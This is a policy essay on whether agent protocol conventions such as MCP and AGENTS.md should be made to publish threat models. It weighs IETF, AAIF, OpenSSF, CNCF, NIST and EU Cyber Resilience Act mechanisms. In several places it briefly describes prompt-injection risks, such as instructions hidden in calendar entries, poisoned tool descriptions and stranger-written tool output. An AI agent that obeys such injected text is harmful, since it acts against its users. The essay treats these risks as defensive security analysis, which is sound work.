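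A reason is more useful than a bare claim of "no new security issues" because a reviewer can disagree with the reason. If the proposal that lets a server store users' answers included the explanation "the server already keeps these answers in its logs", a reviewer could ask who can read the logs.

The draft itself had this problem. McCall pointed out in March that its security section contained the stock sentence that it introduced no new security concerns, followed by several new concerns. One of McCall's suggestions was to move those concerns to another section and keep the stock sentence, with a pointer to them.

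A requirement can be useful even if some authors respond with boilerplate. The average security section got longer after the IETF's mandate, even though some authors wrote almost nothing. But a rule for agent conventions should probably require anyone who writes "none" to explain why. MCP's SEP template currently doesn't require this.

### The dispute over operational considerations

The reviews of this draft are a current argument about whether to add a compulsory section to IETF documents. Eggert (2026), in *Early Review of draft-ietf-opsawg-rfc5706bis-01*, began his response to the requirement with "Oh please no." He objected that:

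- many RFCs don't need the section, and reviewers can already ask for one where it is missing;
- the draft offered no evidence that every working group should take on this work now;
- the IETF is already slow, and "busy-work" would make it slower.

He wanted to delete the requirement and keep the rest as advice for authors who choose to discuss operations. He thought a compulsory section was less justified for operations than for security, though he added that quite a few specifications don't need a security section either.

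Other reviewers were friendlier. Halpern (2026), in *Early Review of draft-ietf-opsawg-rfc5706bis-01*, found the draft useful but thought it went beyond its remit. He could not see how the rule would apply to a document that only describes a problem. Alvestrand, in *draft-ietf-opsawg-rfc5706bis-01 early Artart review*, suggested some corrections and ended with "go for it!"

Slides from the IETF show that the rule's scope grew from standards-track RFCs to all new RFCs in the IETF's own stream. The version of 24 September 2026 covers only those that specify new protocols or extensions, or describe their use. This addresses much of Halpern's complaint but not Eggert's, because the section is still compulsory. Claise and colleagues write that nobody should take their guidance as imposing "new hurdles" on other areas, which is hard to reconcile with a MUST.

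The draft is now with the IETF's leadership. According to the IETF, at least one working group already requires the section in all its applicable drafts.

Eggert's demand for evidence is fair, and it also applies to threat models. Network operators had a similar exchange on the NANOG mailing list in 2011. Joel Jaeggli doubted that another required section would improve drafts. Another participant conceded that he might be right, and that security sections might not have reduced design flaws, but called an operations section a modest reform that "at worst shouldn't hurt anything". Eggert would disagree, since writing one takes authors' time.

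His alternative suits the IETF better than agent conventions because it depends on reviewers who will notice that something is missing, and the IETF has plenty of them. MCP's guidelines don't guarantee such reviewers, so a voluntary section could easily stay empty without anyone objecting.

### The burden on small authors

An individual or small team writing a convention may not know how to write a threat model. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about threat modeling in open-source projects for *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical, and also very hard*. The title gives a fair impression of how the practice can look from inside such a project. If a foundation made a full threat model a condition of entry, some authors would give up. Others would publish without the foundation, since they need only a web page and a few popular products that support the format.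 Their conventions could then spread with less review than under a looser rule.

Magpie doesn't entirely answer this worry, because it has support that somebody who wrote a file format over a weekend will not have. The project belongs to the Apache Software Foundation. Its threat model has nineteen sections and a long appendix, and uses a template from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security. OpenSSF's *Turning AI into the Ultimate Open Source Maintainer Power Tool* (2026) reports that Alpha-Omega has given more than $20 million in grants.

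The requirement could be lighter for simpler conventions. Someone writing a one-page convention could answer four questions in an afternoon, while a protocol like MCP would need a full analysis. This would remove most of the burden, although authors could then disagree about which version applied to them.

### Does AI lower the cost?

AI has made the first draft of a threat model quick and cheap to produce. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that reads a code repository and produces attack trees, which set out the steps an attacker could take towards a goal. An average run took 9.2 minutes and cost $7.78, while the paper describes the manual work as taking several days. A simpler version that called a model only once cost $1.33 but produced 87 attack steps on average, compared with 240 for the full system.

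Somebody still has to check those 240 steps, which would take eight hours at two minutes each. That estimate may be too high because a reviewer can skip obvious duplicates, but checking is still most of the remaining work.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that models produced attack graphs, which are similar diagrams, for 62 to 450 times less than human experts. The saving per exercise was small, however, because the human work cost only $22.50 to $67.50, or 30 to 90 minutes at the assumed wage.

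Evidence on whether AI saves time on whole tasks is mixed. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) finds no standard benchmark for how much time AI saves in security operations. In one randomised trial it cites, analysts worked 22–26% faster with AI, but experts were about 26% slower on one task. The available figures also do not separately measure the time people spend correcting the model's mistakes.

None of these results is about a threat model for a protocol, and ThreatForest's costs are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model. Current models would probably do better. A small author could reasonably ask one for a list of possible attacks and then delete those that don't apply, which is much easier than writing the list from scratch.

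But making threat models easier to draft worsens the boilerplate problem. An author who would once have written "none" can now submit three plausible pages without reading them, and a reviewer will need longer to notice that they have no substance.

### False assurance

A threat model can also do harm by giving readers a false sense of security. Someone choosing between two conventions may prefer the one with the longer security document, even if the document mostly lists attacks that nobody has prevented. The danger is greater if a foundation requires the document, because readers may assume the foundation has checked it.

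The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, but Magpie's maintainers take it seriously enough to list "false friends", features that look like protections but aren't, beside many of their disclaimers. For example, Magpie's `container-gateway` refuses to start certain dangerous containers (packaged programs that run separately from the rest of the machine). Its name suggests isolation, but it won't stop a program that escapes from its container. A prompt that tells the agent never to do something is another false friend, because nothing forces the agent to obey.

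A list like this answers the objection well for people who read it, but most users won't. Someone who installs a weather tool won't open MCP's threat model, so the application's maker has to turn the warning into a default setting or a prompt. Even then, Magpie's threat model relies on the maintainer reading every proposed change before approving it, and maintainers stop reading when they are tired.

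### Better uses of the time

Time spent on a threat model could be spent on something that protects users directly. MCP's July revision supports this objection quite well. Alexander's reasons for removing sessions were that applications disagreed about how long a session lasted, and that sessions made it hard to cache lists of tools. As a side effect, the change removed a way to hijack users' sessions, without any requirement to write a threat model.

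Secure defaults also protect people who never read the documentation. MCP's conformance tests can catch a broken rule in every product that runs them. Formal analysis can find attacks that no author would think of, though it may take months. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, and external audits bring in people who don't share the designers' assumptions.

For a maintainer with one free day, fixing a known unsafe default is almost certainly better than writing about it, though nobody seems to have measured how much an hour of each improves security.

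Most of these alternatives still need part of a threat model. The organiser of a bug bounty has to tell researchers which flaws count, as Magpie's claims and disclaimers do. An auditor needs to know what the designers promised, and a tester needs a rule to test. Even the rule about mismatched headers needed some threat modelling, because somebody had to notice that a gateway and a server might read the same request differently.

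## Who could impose a requirement, and how would it be enforced?

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) is best placed to require threat models, because it hosts MCP, A2A and AGENTS.md and sets the conditions for joining and promotion. Its published criteria don't require them. Standards bodies have stricter rules, but these apply only to authors who submit their work to them. The most relevant European law applies to products built on a convention, not to the convention's text.

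Suppose two developers publish a three-page convention that lets agents arrange meetings for their users, along with a small software library. An agent that follows the convention reads other people's calendar entries, where somebody could easily hide an instruction.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

To join the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a project needs the votes of more than half of all members of the foundation's Technical Committee, and then the approval of its Governing Board. If the AAIF declines a project, it gives reasons, and the project can apply again after three months if it has made progress.

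The foundation's chief technology officer, Surtani (2026), in *Catch Them Early*, describes three stages for accepted projects:

- **Sandbox:** The project needs a working implementation, a named and active maintainer, and either some early outside interest or a credible argument that it should exist.
- **Growth:** Two unaffiliated organisations must use it in production, at least two organisations must have contributed code over six months, and a sponsor on the committee must accept a written growth plan.
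- **Impact:** The project must be in use on a wide scale.

The meeting convention could enter the Sandbox as soon as its library worked. None of these criteria concerns security. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide for applicants, *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF*, mentions "clear governance and security practices" but doesn't define them. A committee member could ask for a threat model on that basis, but the developers could reasonably reply that they had set up an email address for reporting flaws.

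Sandbox projects receive basic infrastructure but no funding, marketing or security scanning. They have a checkpoint after six months, and if they haven't applied for Growth within twelve months, the committee discusses archiving them. The foundation could use this deadline to enforce a threat model requirement by making a threat model a condition for Growth. New projects would then have up to a year to write one.

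Surtani argues for admitting projects early because governance is easier to set up then than to add later. The same is probably true of security analysis.

The AAIF has much less power over conventions that are already successful. Archiving MCP would embarrass the foundation more than it would hurt the protocol. Anthropic also said when it donated MCP that the protocol's governance would not change. More realistically, the foundation could withhold a promotion or offer to pay for a review.

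The Agentic AI Foundation has some reason to act. It found that the number of unpatched vulnerabilities in 116 open-source agent projects had grown about 2.6 times in six months, though part of that growth may come from people searching harder. Its Security & Privacy group could write the requirement. According to the foundation's *Working Groups*, the group wants to establish an industry benchmark for secure agents. Nobody would have to meet that benchmark unless the foundation made it a condition of something it controls.

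### The Open Source Project Security Baseline

OpenSSF, another Linux Foundation body, publishes a list of security practices that open-source projects can adopt. The version of 28 August 2026, OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026), divides them into three levels:

| Level | Which projects | Security analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any project, with or without code | None |
| 2 | Code projects with at least two maintainers and a small number of regular users | An assessment of the most likely and most damaging problems |
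| 3 | Code projects with a large number of regular users | Threat modelling, and an analysis of the places where an attacker could get in |

The library in the example would reach Level 2 once it had a few regular users. The three pages of text would stay at Level 1 however many products followed them, because the higher levels cover only code. None of the 24 Level 1 requirements involves thinking about attackers. AGENTS.md would probably stay at Level 1 too, despite its tens of thousands of users.

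MCP's software kits would clearly belong at Level 3. But the threat modelling at that level covers "critical code paths, functions, and interactions within the system", so the maintainers could analyse a kit thoroughly without considering what an application does with a poisoned tool description.

The wording also doesn't explicitly require a Level 3 project to document its threat modelling, only to "perform" it, whereas many of the Baseline's other requirements explicitly call for documentation. From Level 2 upwards, a project does have to publish a description of the actors in its system and what they can do, so its users might see who is involved without learning how any of them could attack.

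OpenSSF can't penalise a project that ignores the Baseline, but a foundation could, by making a level compulsory. LF AI & Data, the AAIF's sister foundation and the Linux Foundation's older home for AI projects, already does this with an older OpenSSF scheme, the Best Practices badge. A project must earn a Silver badge before it can enter the foundation's incubation stage. The Silver criteria include an "assurance case", which must describe the threat model and identify the trust boundaries.

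Checking is weak because projects certify themselves, as the badge entry for OpenSSF's *agentic-security-harness* explains. A project with a careless threat model could still honestly mark the requirement as met.

### Reviews at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation

The AAIF took its original entry rules from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other software for running services in data centres. The CNCF goes further. Its security guidelines for new projects include a self-assessment, in which the team describes the parts of its system, what each can do, and which security goals the project does and doesn't have. To graduate to the highest stage, a project also needs an independent audit with published results, though it can stay in the foundation without one.

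CNCF TAG Security's *Project lead* estimates that a security review takes the project's team around 80 hours, or much less if the team has already done its own analysis. If the two developers of the meeting convention could each spare four hours a week, they would need about ten weeks.

The work is easier to justify for MCP because there is little of it for such a widely used protocol. A full review of each of the four versions dated from March 2025 to July 2026 would have taken 320 hours over sixteen months, and the real figure would be lower because each review could start from the last one.

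CNCF's process was built for software, but it can also cover a specification. The foundation hosts CloudEvents, a common format for describing events such as "a customer placed an order". The security company Trail of Bits reviewed CloudEvents in 2022, and it graduated in January 2024.

### Moving a convention to the IETF or W3C

If MCP moved to the IETF, its authors would have to write the security considerations section that RFC 3552 calls for, and an area director could block publication over it. At W3C, they would need two such sections and a review by the security and privacy groups. Neither body can impose requirements on a convention that remains outside its standards process.

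Both have work on agents under way. At the IETF, people have posted Internet-Drafts since 2025 on subjects such as how agents find each other and prove whom they act for. Like Syed's draft on MCP, these have no authority until a working group adopts them.

W3C has hosted an AI Agent Protocol Community Group since 2025. Another W3C community group took up WebMCP, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a way for websites to offer tools directly to agents, so that agents don't have to interpret the page. Community groups are open to anyone, and their reports are not W3C standards. W3C's compulsory reviews begin when a specification moves to a formal working group, and browser makers can build a feature before then.

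Moving an existing protocol to a standards body can take years. Google designed QUIC and was already using it widely when the IETF set up a working group for it in 2016. The IETF published its version in May 2021, about four and a half years later. At its recent pace, MCP would go through about ten versions in that time.

Google kept running its own version in the meantime, and agent developers would presumably do the same. A company could keep using the old version of MCP for years while engineers argued about the security of the new one.

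Moving only part of MCP to the IETF would be quicker than moving all of it. MCP already relies on the IETF's OAuth documents for logins, so IETF reviewers have examined that part of its design, though not how MCP uses it. MCP's maintainers could hand over other stable parts and keep control of those that change quickly.

The OpenID Foundation, which writes widely used login standards, could also take on some of this work. Its subgroup on threat modelling for AI identity wrote the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026).

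### NIST and voluntary guidance

That response went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards and security guidance. NIST launched an initiative on agent standards on 17 February 2026. According to *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will write voluntary guidelines, help people develop open agent protocols, and research agent security and identity. A convention's developers face no penalty for ignoring any of this work.

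As part of the initiative, the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols. A funder can make a threat model a condition of a grant. That condition would apply to the specification itself, but only for projects that want the grant.

NIST had already asked the public about agent security in January, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request concentrates on risks that come from the model, such as prompt injection, and sets aside flaws that agents share with other software, so the dispute over how MCP starts local servers would mostly fall outside it.

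NIST came close to the idea of a compulsory threat model when it asked what documentation from the developers of models and "their associated components" would help the companies that build agents with them. An agent convention could count as such a component, although the request doesn't mention conventions. NIST did not include this question among the nine it listed for people with little time to answer.

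Some disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public. This is a fair worry about a product with an unpatched flaw, but a weaker objection to a threat model for an open convention, since attackers can already read the specification and work out the same threats. Maintainers can describe how a kind of attack works without naming the products currently exposed to it.

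In May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* that respondents widely agreed that agents face new kinds of threat and that security concerns are holding back adoption. The roles respondents suggested for government included providing guidance, sharing information and promoting standards, none of which would require anyone to document a threat model.

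On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The draft could help people writing threat models, who don't yet agree on which category prompt injection belongs in. NIST is also still working on agent identity, and a blog series on that subject includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

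NIST guidance sometimes becomes binding when another organization requires it. US defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information have to follow NIST SP 800-171 because the Pentagon writes it into their contracts. Guidance on documenting agent protocols could become binding the same way, but NIST would have to write it first.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to assess the security risks of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Most of the other duties, including the risk assessment, apply from 11 December 2027.

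The assessment resembles a threat model. A manufacturer must analyse the risks to its product, given the product's intended purpose, foreseeable use and operating environment, and the assets it should protect. The manufacturer must use the results when designing the product and keep the assessment up to date while it supports the product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and national authorities can order a product off the market.

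A company that sells a calendar app following the meeting convention would have to consider hostile calendar entries in its assessment. If the app used the developers' library, the company would also have to exercise due diligence about that library, so it might well ask the developers for a threat model. The developers would probably have no obligations if they gave the library away and made no money from it.

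The Act doesn't cover the three pages of text because they are not a product. It also leaves out many online services that aren't part of a product, probably including the research website whose visitors could run commands on the company's server. The maker of a downloadable editor like Windsurf would have a much clearer duty.

The Act places lighter duties on foundations than on manufacturers. It calls an organisation an "open-source software steward" if it gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The AAIF's parent, the Linux Foundation, would probably qualify for projects like MCP's software kits. A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some vulnerabilities and incidents. It doesn't have to carry out the risk assessment required of manufacturers, and authorities can't fine it.

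A steward could still put threat models in its policy. The Act also allows the European Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software, and these might one day include threat models. Neither would create a duty to publish a threat model for a specification.

Even the manufacturer's assessment isn't public. It goes into a technical file that the authorities can request, while customers receive only instructions and warnings about foreseeable risks. If two hundred companies sell products that use MCP, each may privately work out what a poisoned tool description could do, and the next company will still have to repeat the analysis from scratch.

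OpenSSF links many of its Baseline's requirements to parts of the Act. It warns that these links are only references, so meeting the Baseline doesn't show that a product complies with the Act.

### Buyers and registries

A large customer can demand a threat model without waiting for a law. A bank choosing an agent could ask each supplier which text its product treats as trusted and what happens when that text is hostile, and reject any supplier that can't answer.

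Some buyers have already tried this kind of pressure. In April 2025, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer published an open letter asking software suppliers to put security ahead of releasing features quickly. One of the bank's staff also co-chairs the AAIF's working group on governance, risk and regulation, which gives the bank a more direct connection to the conventions.

Governments are large buyers too, but the US government has become less demanding. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a rule that had made software suppliers attest to secure development practices, and left each agency to decide what to ask for.

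Buyers negotiate with vendors, so they affect a convention indirectly. But if thirty vendors receive the same question about MCP, some will pass it on to MCP's maintainers, and it would save everyone work if the maintainers published one answer. Small customers rarely have this influence; someone who installs a free weather tool, for example, has no contract to negotiate.

Registries could help these users by refusing to list servers that don't meet certain conditions. When MCP's official registry opened as a preview in September 2025, it checked that publishers controlled the names they were using and left security scanning to others. OX Security added a test entry to nine of eleven registries, which suggests that listing conditions were often easy to meet.

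A registry could impose a small but useful condition by requiring every publisher to say whether any of its tools return text that strangers can write. The publisher of the weather server with readers' comments would have to answer yes, and an application could then treat that server's results more cautiously. Although dishonest publishers would lie, the requirement might lead honest ones to notice the problem for the first time. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, it would apply to the servers built on a convention, not to the convention itself.

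### Four designs compared

| Design | Cost | Enforcer | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory heading** | A few minutes for each proposal | The convention's maintainers, or a script | Almost every specification has a section, but many sections say very little |
| **Compulsory questions** | An afternoon for a one-page convention, and probably several days for a protocol | The maintainers, or the AAIF as a condition of promotion | Most specifications name their attackers and residual risks, though careless answers can pass |
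| **Outside review before a stable release** | Around 80 hours for the project's team, plus the reviewers' time or fees | The AAIF or a standards body, by withholding approval | Reviewers find some threats that the authors missed, and some releases take longer |
| **Legal duty on products** | A separate analysis by every manufacturer | National authorities, with fines and orders to withdraw products | Manufacturers take the work seriously, but much of it stays private and the specification may not change |

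MCP proposals must already include the heading. To require answers to the questions as well, MCP would have to change its proposal template and let maintainers return proposals with missing answers. AGENTS.md has no proposal process like MCP's, but the AAIF could apply the same questions to it, and the answers could appear on its existing page.

Outside review needs a clear rule for when it is required. Requiring it for every MCP proposal would quickly overload reviewers, while requiring it only for "stable" releases would tempt authors to label everything experimental. Reviewing each dated version of MCP is a convenient compromise because developers build products on those versions. In 2026, two months passed between the release candidate and the final version, which is probably enough time for a review but not for a major redesign if the review finds serious problems.

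The AAIF would also need to find reviewers. The IETF relies on about fifty volunteers, and CNCF projects often get outside funding for their audits. If one in ten of the AAIF's 305 member organisations lent a security specialist for a week each year, the foundation would have about thirty weeks of review time annually. Many of those specialists would work for companies that build on the conventions, so the foundation would need conflict-of-interest rules.

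The designs would also have caught different failures. Asking who can choose the startup command would have exposed the assumption behind MCP's local servers, even if Anthropic had kept that design. Outside reviewers might have objected to the merged list of tools before products depended on it. Windsurf's unprotected settings file was a fault in one product, so a reviewer of MCP could easily have missed it. A manufacturer's own risk assessment should have included it.
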